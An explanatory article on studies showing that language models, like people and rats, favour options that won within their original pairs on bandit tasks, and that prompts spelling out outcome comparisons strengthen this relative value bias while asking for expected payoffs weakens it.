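# How prompts that compare options change the decision biases of language models

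## Learning from outcomes, and absolute versus relative value

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. People also use these models to make decisions. The model reads a description of some options, often with a record of their past outcomes, and picks one. A *standard prompt* lists past outcomes neutrally, for instance that one slot machine paid 19 dollars and another paid 15. A *comparison prompt* also states how they compare, for instance that the first machine paid 4 dollars more than the second. The comparison adds no new information, since it can be calculated from the listed outcomes, but it changes which options language models prefer. The psychologist William Hayes, with Nicolas Yax and Stefano Palminteri, ran the central experiments on this effect, using a design adapted from laboratory studies of people.

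### Learning from a prompt

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, but the model can still pick up a new task from the text it is given. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, describe this *in-context learning* as using only the information in the prompt, with no further training. The model computes each next word from all the words before it, so the same weights may give a different answer after twenty lines about slot machines than after an empty record.

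Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can learn from outcomes recorded in the prompt. The first prompt states the goal, to win as much money as possible, and asks the model to choose between two machines. After the model answers, a program draws an outcome for each machine, adds both to the record as a new line, and sends the whole prompt again with the next choice at the end. The model keeps nothing between requests, so it can see earlier outcomes only in this record. A model counts as having learned if it picks the better machine more often as the record grows.

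A language model has every outcome in its prompt and could, in principle, average them before each choice, while a person doing the same task must remember them.

### Slot machines in fixed pairs

The task is a *bandit task*, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The chooser repeatedly picks between options and has to learn their payoffs from the outcomes. In the first part, the *learning phase*, the options appear in fixed groups, usually pairs. After each choice, the chooser sees the outcome of every option in the group, which psychologists call complete feedback. Under partial feedback, the chooser sees only the outcome of the chosen option.

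The *transfer test* then pairs every machine with every other and shows no new outcomes, so for a language model the record stops growing. If the chooser saw outcomes, it could correct a mistaken preference within a few rounds, and the experimenter would be measuring new learning.

One version, which Hayes and colleagues took from an earlier human study, has eight machines in four pairs. Their average payoffs are 15 and 18 dollars in the first pair, 21 and 24 in the second, 27 and 30 in the third, and 33 and 36 in the last.

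| Pair | Machine | Average payoff | Compared with its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $15 | about $3 less |
| First | B | $18 | about $3 more |
| Second | C | $21 | about $3 less |
| Second | D | $24 | about $3 more |

The third column gives each machine's *absolute value*, which is its average payoff regardless of its partner. The last column gives its *relative value*, which is how its outcomes compared with its partner's. In the 2025 experiments, Hayes and colleagues classified an option as having high relative value if most of its outcomes beat its partner's. They counted rounds won rather than average payoff because people sometimes prefer an option that usually wins even when it pays less overall.

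Suppose a learner keeps a running estimate for each machine and moves it a little towards each new outcome. If it records outcomes in dollars, its estimates settle near 15, 18, 21 and 24 for A, B, C and D. If it records only how far each outcome is above or below the average of the two outcomes in that round, its estimates settle near −1.5 for A and C and near +1.5 for B and D. Either way, it chooses well during the learning phase, taking B over A and D over C.

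Both learners are then offered a choice between B and C, a pair that neither has seen. The first learner compares 18 with 21 and takes C. The second compares +1.5 with −1.5 and takes B, giving up 3 dollars on average each time. It can't detect this loss from its estimates, because subtracting the average of each round has removed the difference between a low-paying pair and a high-paying one. *Relative value bias* is choosing options with higher relative value more often than a payoff-maximizing agent would.

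B against C is an *incongruent choice* because the option with higher relative value pays less. In a *congruent choice*, such as D against A, that option pays more. The eight machines make 28 possible pairs, of which 16 set a former winner against a former loser. Ten of the 16 are congruent, including the four original pairs, and six are incongruent. The other 12 match two winners or two losers. A learner that remembered only which machines used to win would get the ten congruent choices right, get the six incongruent ones wrong, and guess on the other 12, so it would average 16 correct answers out of 28, or 57%. Because this is above chance, overall accuracy can hide the bias, and much of the evidence about it comes from the six incongruent pairs.

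### How people choose after the pairs change

The clearest human example comes from *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017). In one experiment, people learned about one pair of options that paid off 60% and 10% of the time, and another pair that paid off 80% and 70% of the time. When they first had to choose between the 60% option and the 80% option, they preferred the 60% one. Both had been the better option in their pair, but the 60% option's advantage was 50 percentage points and the 80% option's was only 10.

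An earlier experiment by Klein and colleagues suggests that people were not merely confused by the sudden new pairing. Two options each gave a reward 80% of the time, but one had been learned beside an option that did so 20% of the time and the other beside an option at 60%. People preferred the one learned beside the 20% option, whereas confusion would have led them to choose at random.

The size of the prize produces the same distortion. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested 60 people on pairs of options in which the prize was either 1 euro or 10 cents. In each pair, one option won the prize 75% of the time and the other 25%, so the better 10-cent option was worth an average of 7.5 cents per choice and the worse 1-euro option 25 cents. Yet across the transfer test, people chose the better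 10-cent option 71% of the times it was available and the worse 1-euro option only 41%. They also chose the 10-cent option more often when the two were paired directly.

The eight-machine task comes from *Reinforcement learning in and out of context* (Hayes and Wedell, 2022; in print 2023). Participants in that study also favoured the former winners, in one case over an option that paid 15 more on average. Some participants were given a secondary task that directed their attention to absolute or relative outcomes. Thinking about expected payoffs weakened the bias but did not remove it.

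Touchard and Hayes (2025), in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?*, tested 50 students with the same eight average payoffs, in points instead of dollars. The students saw each pair 30 times, with both outcomes shown each time, and by the end of the learning phase they chose correctly 87% of the time. In the transfer test, they chose correctly on 86% of the original pairs and 83% of the new congruent pairs, but on only 39% of the incongruent pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

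The students scored 63% on the remaining pairs, which contained two former winners or two former losers. A purely relative learner would have scored 50% on these pairs and close to zero on the incongruent ones, so the students had kept some sense of absolute value. Touchard and Hayes fitted learning models to each student's choices, and a mixture of absolute and relative valuation best described 80% of the students. Researchers can quantify such a mixture in both people and language models.

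### The same preference in rats

In 2026 Lachlan Ferguson, Magdalena Soukupova and colleagues extended the finding to another species. *Humans and Rats*, a summary from INCIA, the Bordeaux institute that led the work, describes closely matched tasks in which people won money and rats won food. The options formed a rich pair, A and B, and a poor pair, C and D. In the most telling version, A always gave a reward, B did so 62.5% of the time, C 37.5%, and D never. B was therefore better than C, even though B was the worse option in its pair and C was the better option in its own.

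According to the preprint's *Supplemental Tables*, people chose B on only 27% of their first encounters with the new pair, and rats chose it on 33% of trials in their first session with the pair. People's first encounters are the most informative because this transfer phase showed them the outcome of each option they chose, which let them correct themselves. Over all their trials, they chose B 46% of the time. The pairing also distorted people's estimates of how often each option won. When asked afterwards, they underestimated B relative to C by about 27 percentage points, enough to cancel B's real lead of 25 points.

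Researchers still dispute whether relative valuation causes these effects. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) pools 15 human datasets and finds that people later prefer, and overvalue, the options they chose more often while learning. Since people mostly choose the better option in each pair, habit would produce much the same pattern. Klein and colleagues had checked for this in the trials where their bias appeared and found no such link. Attention is another possible cause. The University of Hamburg's *New publication in Nature Communications* summarizes a 2026 study of 105 people that explains context effects with a model in which looking at an option for longer changes its absolute value. The eye-tracking data of Touchard and Hayes are evidence against this explanation, because a model of absolute values that summed only the outcomes people looked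 at was the best fit for just 2 of their 50 students.

The habit account, at least, hardly applies to the language-model experiments. The prompt lists what both machines delivered but not which one the model chose, as Hayes and colleagues point out, so the model has no history of choices to repeat.

### What seeing both outcomes does

If relative valuation comes from comparing outcomes, making outcomes easier to compare should strengthen it. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* by giving people complete feedback for some pairs of options and partial feedback for others. Some pairs involved winning money and others losing it.

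Complete feedback improved choices during learning but led people to misrank two options in the later test. The worse option of a winning pair won 25% of the time and was worth +12.5 cents on average, while the better option of a losing pair lost 25% of the time and was worth −12.5 cents on average. After complete feedback, people chose the losing option more often than the winning one, a reversal that did not appear after partial feedback. They still generally preferred winning options to losing ones, but their choices got worse in the middle of the range, where absolute and relative value disagree.

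Bavard and colleagues found the same two effects in their second experiment. Showing both outcomes made learning more accurate and strengthened the tendency to value each outcome relative to its own pair.

The work on rats includes a relevant comparison, although it was designed for another purpose. The rats had mostly met the options one at a time, so the researchers put a new group of people through the same procedure. When B was rewarded 62.5% of the time and C 37.5%, these people chose B on 51% of first encounters, against 27% for people who had seen both outcomes together. The gap may not be due to the display alone, because the two groups had different instructions and the new group complained of boredom. The new group also still showed the bias, choosing B on only 24% of first encounters when B and C were each rewarded half the time.

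This trade-off motivated the comparison prompt. In these experiments, a language model's record always includes both outcomes, so the experimenter cannot add complete feedback but can add the comparison itself in words. Hayes and colleagues predicted that this would affect a language model as easier comparison affects people, improving choices in the old pairs and worsening them in the new ones.

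### Why relative learning can be efficient

Judging outcomes relative to the other options can lose people and rats food and money, but it helps with learning to avoid losses. Someone who avoids a loss gets nothing, and an outcome of zero gives a learner that scores outcomes in absolute terms nothing to reinforce. Such a learner should do worse at avoiding losses than at seeking gains, but people do equally well at both. Palminteri and colleagues explain this with a learner that also tracks the average value of each pair of options and subtracts it from every outcome. When a pair offers only losses or zero, its average is negative, so a zero scores as positive and is reinforced.

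Fitting both kinds of learner to people's choices tested the explanation. Under partial feedback, the absolute learner ended with a gap between the good and bad options of 25.6 cents in winning pairs and 15.9 cents in losing pairs, which predicts a difference in accuracy that people did not show. For the relative learner, the gaps were 17.3 and 15.1 cents, which were not significantly different.

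Small stakes raise a similar difficulty. If a learner scores outcomes on a fixed scale wide enough for 1-euro prizes, the difference between winning 10 cents and winning nothing takes up only a tenth of the scale and is easily lost in noise. Rescaling each outcome to the range of its own pair makes the small prize as easy to learn about as the large one. Bavard and colleagues relate this to how neurons adapt their firing to the range of signals they receive, so that a limited range of firing rates can represent very different situations. Their participants adjusted only partially, and still chose somewhat better when a euro was at stake.

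Palminteri and Lebreton (2021), in their review of this work, *Context-dependent outcome encoding in human reinforcement learning*, argue that valuing outcomes relative to their context may be optimal for processing information or for the environments people live in, while undermining people's ability to generalize. Someone who only ever chooses between A and B needs to know only that B is better, but would need B's average payoff to compare it with a new option, C.

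## The first experiment: one task, five ways of writing the prompt

In December 2023 and January 2024, Hayes and colleagues gave four language models the eight-machine task and obtained the first evidence of relative value bias in such models. The results differed greatly across the five versions of the prompt. Offered the 18-dollar and 21-dollar machines, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo chose the 21-dollar machine in 17% of runs with the standard prompt, 3% with the comparison prompt, and 97% when instructed to estimate the payoffs first.

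### Putting the task into words

Each of the four pairs came up five times in random order, which made 20 learning rounds. The transfer test then offered each of the 28 possible pairs once. Hayes and colleagues did 30 runs per model, each consisting of both parts.

In the original task, people played many more rounds, with payoffs that varied more. Hayes and colleagues cut the number of rounds to keep the prompts short, and compensated by giving each machine's outcomes a standard deviation of only 1 dollar, so that a few outcomes would be enough to identify the better machine. This makes the task easy for anything that can average, even when the machines are only 3 dollars apart. Over five outcomes each, the 18-dollar machine's average would match or beat the 21-dollar machine's only a few times in a million runs.

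At the start of each run, the program randomly assigned the letters A to H to the machines. On each trial, it also shuffled the order of the two options. A model's tendency to pick the letter B, or whichever machine came first, would therefore not favour any particular payoff over the 30 runs.

Option names can strongly affect choices, even in much newer models. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a bandit task with three options. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best was named "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's loss from choosing badly was 79% of the maximum possible. With random strings as names, it was 16%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was less affected, with a loss of 27% under the misleading names and 15% under random strings.

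The standard prompt told the models to name their choice without explaining it, which kept them from writing out any calculation. Hayes and colleagues kept each model's default randomness setting, so the same prompt could produce different answers. They also tried telling the models to pretend to be human, which had little effect.

### Which models learned the pairs

The four models were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, and Llama-2-70B and Llama-2-13B from Meta. When a pair first came up, the models had no outcomes to learn from and chose at about chance. By the fifth time, GPT-4-Turbo chose the better machine 99% of the time, Llama-2-70B 82%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 71% and Llama-2-13B 58%. Llama-2-13B's result was not significantly better than guessing.

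Hayes and colleagues dropped GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B at this point. The reason is clear for Llama-2-13B, since a model that has not learned which machine wins each pair cannot favour the winners later. It is less clear for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had learned something. The results below therefore cover only the two best learners of the four models.

Both models are now old. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down this version of GPT-4-Turbo in 2026, so outside researchers can no longer repeat that half of the experiment. Llama-2-70B is an open model that people can still run on their own hardware.

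### What changes in each version

Two of the four new versions change only the record of past outcomes, and the other two change only the instruction at the end. The samples below use a round in which machine B paid 19 dollars and machine E paid 15.

| Version | What changes | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ("Baseline") | Nothing | Both outcomes on one numbered line: B 19 dollars, E 15 dollars |
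| Comparison ("Regret") | The record | "which is 4 dollars more than slot machine E delivered" |
| Broken Contexts | The record | "slot machine B delivered 19 dollars", on its own line |
| Feelings | The instruction | "think about how positive or negative you currently feel" |
| Expected Outcomes | The instruction | "think about how much money you would expect to win" |

Each sentence in the comparison prompt begins with whichever machine the program happened to list first in that round, so the same outcomes could also appear as E paying 4 dollars less than B.

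The "Regret" prompt is named after what people feel when they compare the outcome they got with one they missed. The name fits only loosely, because the record does not show which outcome the model missed.

Unlike the comparison prompt, Broken Contexts puts each outcome on its own line and removes the round numbers, so nothing marks the two outcomes as belonging together. The lines stay in their original order, so a careful reader could still notice that B and E always appear next to each other. Hayes and colleagues predicted that this version would weaken the bias.

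The Feelings and Expected Outcomes versions come from Hayes and Wedell's study of people. Feelings asks the model to rate each of the two machines from 1, extremely negative, to 7, extremely positive. Expected Outcomes asks it to estimate how many dollars it would win from each. Both ask for two numbers before the choice, but only Expected Outcomes asks for dollars, which makes them useful to compare. If producing any numbers were enough to improve the choice, both should help.

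### A score that separates absolute from relative valuation

Each machine appears in seven of the 28 transfer choices, once against every other machine. Its *choice rate* is the share of those seven in which the model picks it.

A model that always maximized payoffs would never pick the 15-dollar machine. It would pick the 18-dollar machine only over the 15-dollar one, for a choice rate of 1/7. The rate would be 2/7 for the 21-dollar machine, and so on up to the 36-dollar machine, which the model would pick in all seven comparisons. Plotted in order of payoff, these choice rates form a straight rising line.

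Now suppose a model's choices depend only on which machine used to win each pair. It always picks a former winner over any of the four former losers. Between two winners or two losers, it picks at random. Each winner is therefore chosen over all four losers and in about half of its three comparisons with other winners, for a choice rate of 5.5/7, or 79%. Each loser is chosen only in about half of its three comparisons with other losers, for a rate of 1.5/7, or 21%. In order of payoff, the machines alternate between loser and winner, so the choice rates run 21%, 79%, 21%, 79% and so on, which is the zig-zag that Hayes and colleagues looked for.

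They condensed the pattern into one number, the *contrast score*:

contrast = average choice rate of the $21, $27 and $33 machines − average choice rate of the $18, $24 and $30 machines

The machines in the first group are former losers, and they pay 3 dollars more on average than the former winners in the second group. The score leaves out the 15-dollar and 36-dollar machines because both kinds of valuation rank them the same way: the 15-dollar machine pays the least and is a former loser, and the 36-dollar machine pays the most and is a former winner.

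The payoff maximizer scores 4/7 − 3/7, or about +0.14, and the purely relative chooser scores 1.5/7 − 5.5/7, or about −0.57. So a positive score indicates absolute valuation, and a negative score indicates relative valuation.

Because the scale is lopsided, a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. A model that guessed every time would score zero on average, and so would one that followed payoffs in four choices out of five and the old rankings in the fifth. Telling such models apart requires looking at their choices on individual pairs.

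### The six pairs where the two kinds of value conflict

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model chose the better payer in the six incongruent pairs. A lower number means the model more often chose the former winner, which paid less.

| Model and version | $18 or $21 | $24 or $27 | $30 or $33 | $18 or $27 | $24 or $33 | $18 or $33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, standard | 17% | 13% | 13% | 80% | 57% | 90% |
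| GPT-4-Turbo, comparison | 3% | 3% | 3% | 31% | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Feelings | 30% | 20% | 27% | 70% | 69% | 100% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Expected Outcomes | 97% | 100% | 80% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Broken Contexts | 87% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-70B, standard | 50% | 53% | 47% | 63% | 57% | 87% |
| Llama-2-70B, comparison | 13% | 17% | 10% | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama-2-70B, Feelings | 60% | 63% | 57% | 87% | 67% | 100% |
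| Llama-2-70B, Expected Outcomes | 80% | 80% | 93% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Llama-2-70B, Broken Contexts | 50% | 53% | 43% | 80% | 60% | 87% |

Each figure is based on about 30 choices, one per run, so a figure of 3% represents a single run. The margin of error for a figure near 50% is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Small differences between neighbouring cells therefore mean little, but the main effects are far larger.

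With the standard prompt, GPT-4-Turbo usually chose the former winner when doing so cost it 3 dollars. When it would have cost 15 dollars, the model chose the higher-paying option in 90% of runs. It had evidently learned something about absolute payoffs, and the old rankings outweighed them only when the difference was small. The model's contrast score was significantly negative.

Averaged over the six pairs, GPT-4-Turbo was right 45% of the time. Touchard and Hayes found a similar rate, 39%, for students, who had seen more rounds and whose outcomes varied twice as much.

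Llama-2-70B, by contrast, chose the better-paying option about half the time in the three pairs with a 3-dollar gap, and its contrast score did not differ significantly from zero. This looks more like guessing than a preference for former winners, although the figures are too noisy to rule out a weak bias.

### Adding the comparisons

The comparison prompt produced the largest bias of the five versions in both models. In each of the three pairs with a 3-dollar gap, GPT-4-Turbo chose the higher-paying option in only one run. Even with 15 dollars at stake, it chose that option only 63% of the time, down from 90%.

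The change was larger in Llama-2-70B, whose average over the six pairs fell from 60% to 16%, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 45% to 20%. Llama-2-70B chose the 33-dollar machine over the 18-dollar machine in only 6 of 30 runs, though the record showed five payoffs of around 33 dollars for one and five of around 18 for the other. Widening the gap from 3 dollars to 15 hardly improved its choices. A purely relative chooser would do almost the same, whereas GPT-4-Turbo's choices still depended somewhat on the size of the payoffs.

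The model that showed no clear bias under neutral wording became the more biased of the two when the record spelled out the comparisons. Testing only the standard prompt would not have revealed this.

These results show that comparisons lead to worse choices when the pairs change. The evidence that they improve choices within the old pairs comes from the larger 2025 study.

### Asking for expected payoffs first

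Estimating payoffs nearly removed the bias in both models. Averaged over the six incongruent pairs, GPT-4-Turbo chose the higher-paying option 95% of the time, and Llama-2-70B did so 91% of the time. People had improved less in Hayes and Wedell's study.

The Feelings version had little effect on choices, and the ratings zig-zagged, with former winners scoring higher than their payoffs justified. The effect of asking for two numbers before the choice therefore depended on which numbers the prompt asked for.

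The experiment cannot separate two possible reasons why the dollar estimates worked. The instruction told the models which quantity mattered, and it also led them to state two estimates just before choosing, so they could simply pick the larger. Hayes and colleagues also did not combine the instruction with the comparison record. Estimating payoffs corrected choices based on a neutral record, but it is unknown whether it would have kept Llama-2-70B from choosing 18 dollars over 33.

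In the follow-up, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (the preprint of the 2025 study), Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) cite the estimation result as promising but do not test any prompts meant to reduce the bias. They describe the earlier evidence as "limited to a single task and just two models", which is true of the evidence for the remedy as well as for the bias.

Another approach is to replace the round-by-round record with the average reward observed so far for each option, as Austin and colleagues did. They adapted this format from the prompt that had worked best in an earlier study of language models on bandit tasks. The summary leaves out individual rounds, so it doesn't show the model which options were previously paired. However, their study did not include a transfer test, so it does not show whether such a summary prevents relative value bias.

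### Breaking up the pairs

For GPT-4-Turbo, rearranging the record worked almost as well as asking for estimates. When each outcome was on its own line and the rounds weren't numbered, the model chose the 21-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one 87% of the time, up from 17%. It was right every time in all three pairs with a gap of 9 dollars or more. The instruction and the dollar amounts were the same as in the standard prompt. Much of this model's bias therefore depended on how the record grouped the outcomes. Broken Contexts changed the lines and removed the round numbering at the same time, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

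Splitting the lines did not help Llama-2-70B. Its choices in the 3-dollar pairs stayed at about chance, and its average over all six pairs was 62%, against 60% with the standard prompt. One likely reason is that it had no clear bias under the standard prompt for the new layout to remove. Instead, it had trouble using the payoffs at all when they were close together. Asking for estimates raised its accuracy in those pairs to between 80% and 93%.

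Estimating payoffs helped both models, but rearranging the record helped only the stronger one. This difference limits the practical advice from the experiment.

### Why forgetting does not explain the errors

In people, relative value bias could partly be a failure of memory, because someone who remembers that a machine was "the good one" but forgets how much it paid will make the errors described above.

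The language models did not have to remember any outcomes. When GPT-4-Turbo chose the 18-dollar machine over the 21-dollar one, its prompt contained all five outcomes for each machine.

GPT-4-Turbo could find and use the payoffs in the record, but with the standard prompt it mostly did not. It went from 17% correct with that prompt to 97% with the Expected Outcomes version, which used the same kind of record but a different instruction. This is strong evidence against another possible explanation, that the models overlooked some lines or could not work out averages from so long a record. Models may not use every number in a prompt. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work by Romuald Janik, who found that language models recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do, even when the whole list is in front of them.

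The record leaves out the model's own choices, so habit cannot explain the bias. The omission also weakens an explanation that Molinaro and Collins (2023) proposed for the bias in people. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that people add a small internal reward to an outcome whenever they have picked the best option available. Options that used to be the best available would collect this bonus more often and come to seem more valuable than they are. Hayes and colleagues reject this explanation for language models because they assume, without testing it, that the models have no intrinsic goals. A stronger reason is that a model cannot reward itself for a good choice if the prompt does not show what it chose.

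Hayes and colleagues conclude that the bias can arise from the way language models process text. They suggest that it may come from the models' internal workings, from patterns in the human writing used to train them, or from both. Because the bias appeared in models from two companies, they doubt that it is specific to either company's models.

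## Effects on choices across five tasks and four models

The first experiment used a single task, and only two of its models learned that task well enough to analyse. In March and April 2024, Hayes and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in 2025, with five tasks, four models and two prompts. On average, adding comparisons to the record improved the models' choices in the learning phase and worsened them in the transfer test, but the effects varied considerably between models. Llama-2-70B had one of the largest gains in the learning phase and also improved slightly in the transfer test.

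### Five tasks from studies of people

All five tasks come from earlier studies of people, and Hayes and colleagues rewrote them as text about slot machines. They chose tasks that differ in the number of machines, the size of the payoffs and how chance is involved.

| Task | Groups | Payoffs | Rounds per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 4 pairs | Win or lose €1 or €0.10, with a probability of 25% or 75%; otherwise nothing | 12 |
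| Win rates | 2 pairs | 1 point, with a probability of 10% or 40% in one pair and 60% or 90% in the other; otherwise nothing | 30 |
| Eight-machine | 4 pairs | Averages from $15 to $36, with small random variation | 15 |
| Pairs and triplets | 2 pairs, 2 triplets | Averages of $14, $32, $50 or $86, with small random variation | 15 |
| Frequent winners | 4 pairs | One machine in each pair always pays the same amount, while the other has two possible payoffs | 15 |

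The eight-machine task is the same as in the first experiment, but with 15 rounds per pair instead of five. The gains-and-losses task is based on the 2018 study by Bavard and colleagues. In two of the task's pairs, a model can at best lose less often.

The frequent-winners task separates winning often from paying more on average. In one pair of machines, the first pays 27 dollars four times out of five and 12 dollars otherwise, for an average of 24. The other always pays 26. Over 15 rounds, the first machine wins 12 times by 1 dollar and loses three times by 14 dollars, so a chooser that counted wins would pick it and earn 2 dollars less per round on average. People sometimes prefer such machines, and the language models did too.

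In the three tasks where payoffs are all-or-nothing or switch between two amounts, Hayes and colleagues fixed how often each payoff occurred. For example, a machine with a 75% chance of winning won exactly 9 of its 12 rounds. By the end of the learning phase, the averages in the record ranked the machines correctly in every run, so wrong choices in the transfer test cannot be due to unlucky draws.

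### Models, prompts and answers

The four models were newer versions of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, Meta's Llama-2-70B, and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B. All four had extra training for chat or following instructions.

The standard and comparison prompts again differed only in the record of past outcomes. In Hayes and colleagues' January 2024 wording, each comparison line still gave both amounts, so a model could average them. The January records did not mark which machine the model chose, and the 2025 account of the procedure mentions no such mark.

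As in the first experiment, the prompts told the models not to explain their choices, so the results describe immediate answers only.

Hayes and colleagues set each model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. At that setting a model gives its most probable answer, so the same prompt should always produce the same choice. The first experiment had used the default settings, at which a model that leans slightly towards one machine will sometimes pick the other. At zero, it picks the favoured machine every time. The choice rates below therefore measure how often a model leaned towards an option, with little information about how strongly.

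Runs differed in the outcomes, the machines' letters and the order of the options, which the program drew at random. The experiment had 30 runs for each combination of task, model and prompt, for a total of 1,200 runs and about 103,000 choices. Hayes and colleagues discarded the 1.4% of answers that did not follow the required format, most of them from the pairs-and-triplets task.

### Opposite effects in learning and transfer

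Averaged over all tasks and models, the two prompts gave these results:

| Measure | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the learning phase | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy in the transfer test | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Transfer choices of the option with higher relative value | 69.8% | 82.9% |

Accuracy is the share of choices that went to the option with the highest average payoff. All three differences are far larger than chance would produce. The comparisons cut errors in the learning phase by more than a quarter and raised errors in the transfer test by about a sixth. (Transfer accuracy with the standard prompt is higher than learning accuracy because the learning average includes the early rounds, when the record was almost empty.)

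Hayes and colleagues had predicted this pattern from research on people. People who see both outcomes get more information than people who see one, and they can also compare the outcomes more easily. The language-model result is cleaner in this respect, because the models received both outcomes under either prompt and the wording alone made the difference.

A drop of 3.7 percentage points in transfer accuracy can hide a larger loss in incongruent pairs, where the machine with the higher relative value has the lower absolute value, if the model improves on congruent pairs. Suppose a model in the eight-machine task gets 8 of the 10 congruent pairs and 3 of the 6 incongruent pairs right. If it then starts to choose the former winner every time, it gets all 10 congruent pairs right and all 6 incongruent pairs wrong, but its total falls by only one correct answer out of 28, or 3.6 points.

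Once differences between tasks and models are set aside, the choice of prompt accounts for 28% of the remaining variation in how often a run favoured higher relative value (the table's last row), compared with 11% for learning accuracy and 4% for transfer accuracy.

### What an ideal chooser would do

Choosing the option with higher relative value is often correct, so a high rate of such choices does not prove bias. Hayes and colleagues compared each rate with that of an ideal agent that always picks the higher-paying option.

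In the eight-machine task, the four former winners pay 18, 24, 30 and 36 dollars, which is more than one, two, three and all four of the former losers, respectively. An ideal agent therefore picks the former winner in 10 of the 16 choices between a former winner and a former loser, or 62.5%. A higher rate indicates relative value bias.

The same calculation gives a different ideal for most of the other tasks. In the win-rates task, four transfer pairs differ in relative value, and the only incongruent one compares the 40% machine with the 60% machine, so the ideal rate is three out of four. In the frequent-winners task, the machine that usually won is the right choice in half of the 16 pairs.

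| Task | Ideal rate | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| Win rates | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight-machine | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Pairs and triplets | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Frequent winners | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

Each rate is an average over the four models, with a margin of error of about 2 points. With the standard prompt, the rate was significantly above the ideal only in the eight-machine and frequent-winners tasks. With the comparison prompt, it was significantly above the ideal in every task except pairs and triplets, though only by a few points in the win-rates task.

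These rates also set a minimum on how often the models chose wrongly in incongruent pairs. In the eight-machine task with the comparison prompt, the models chose a former winner in 92.6% of 16 choices, or 14.8 on average. At most ten of those can be correct, so at least 4.8 came from the six incongruent pairs. On average, then, the models took the lower-paying machine in at least 80% of incongruent choices. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 26% with the standard prompt. The true figures are higher if the models also missed some congruent choices.

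### Where the benchmark can mislead

The ideal rate is a good reference point for a model that rarely chooses at random. Random choices move the rate towards 50%, which is below the ideal in four of the five tasks, so they can hide a bias. In the eight-machine task, a model that chose at random in three quarters of these choices and took the former winner in the rest would score 62.5%, exactly the ideal rate, but would choose wrongly in most incongruent pairs.

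At temperature zero, a model may choose a machine because of its letter or its place in the list. The program shuffled both, so these choices average out like random guesses, even though the model isn't choosing at random.

A rate near the ideal therefore doesn't show by itself that the models chose accurately, since a mixture of random choices and bias could produce the same rate. This applies to the gains-and-losses task with the standard prompt, where the models scored 64.3% against an ideal of 62.5%, and to the win-rates task, where they scored just under the ideal. A rate clearly above the ideal is much stronger evidence of bias, because random choices would have lowered it.

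Random choice can't hide or produce a bias in the frequent-winners task, because guessing and ideal choice both give a rate of 50%. The rate of 72.1% with the comparison prompt implies that the models picked the lower-paying machine in at least 44% of incongruent choices. The rate with the standard prompt was closer to 50%, at 57.7%, but it is probably the best evidence in the experiment that a neutral record is enough to cause some bias.

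The pairs-and-triplets task has the opposite defect, since it has no incongruent choices. Of its 45 transfer pairs, 32 differ in relative value, and in 30 of those the relatively better machine also pays more. In the other two, both machines pay 50 dollars on average, but one was the best in its group and the other was the middle machine in a triplet with an 86-dollar machine. An ideal agent has no reason to prefer either machine in these ties, so it picks the relatively better one half the time. On average, it therefore picks the relatively better machine in 31 of the 32 pairs, or 96.9%.

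Even a model that always chose the option with the higher relative value could exceed this ideal by only 3 points, and a few random choices would cancel that excess. The task could hardly have revealed a bias, so finding none is only weak evidence against one. The comparison prompt raised the rate from 81.1% to 93.6%, which in this task mostly means more correct choices.

Averaging over the five tasks hides the models' biases. With the standard prompt, the models' mean rate was 69.8%, close to the mean ideal rate of 69.4%, because a large shortfall in the pairs-and-triplets task was offset by an excess in the eight-machine and frequent-winners tasks.

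### Differences between the models

The two open models, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, gained the most from comparisons in the learning phase, especially in the two tasks whose payoffs vary around an average. GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing, but by the end of the learning phase it was already at or near perfect accuracy in four of the five tasks, leaving little room for improvement.

When a model had already learned which machine was better in each pair, the comparison prompt made its choices worse in the transfer test and did not improve them in the learning phase.

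In the transfer test, comparisons slightly improved overall accuracy only for Llama-2-70B, which was also the least accurate model, at 64.1% over both prompts. This is probably because it had the most room to improve on congruent pairs. If a model often gets even those wrong, learning who won each pair will correct many errors, which can outweigh the new errors in incongruent pairs.

With the comparison prompt, Llama-2-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral-8x7B strongly preferred the 18-dollar machine to the 33-dollar one, so Llama-2-70B's improvement did not mean that it was choosing by payoff. By then the record listed 15 outcomes for each of the two machines, three times as many as in the first experiment. Hayes and colleagues do not report this preference for GPT-4-Turbo. All the models erred more often when two machines paid similar amounts, but the comparisons also caused errors when the amounts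 differed greatly.

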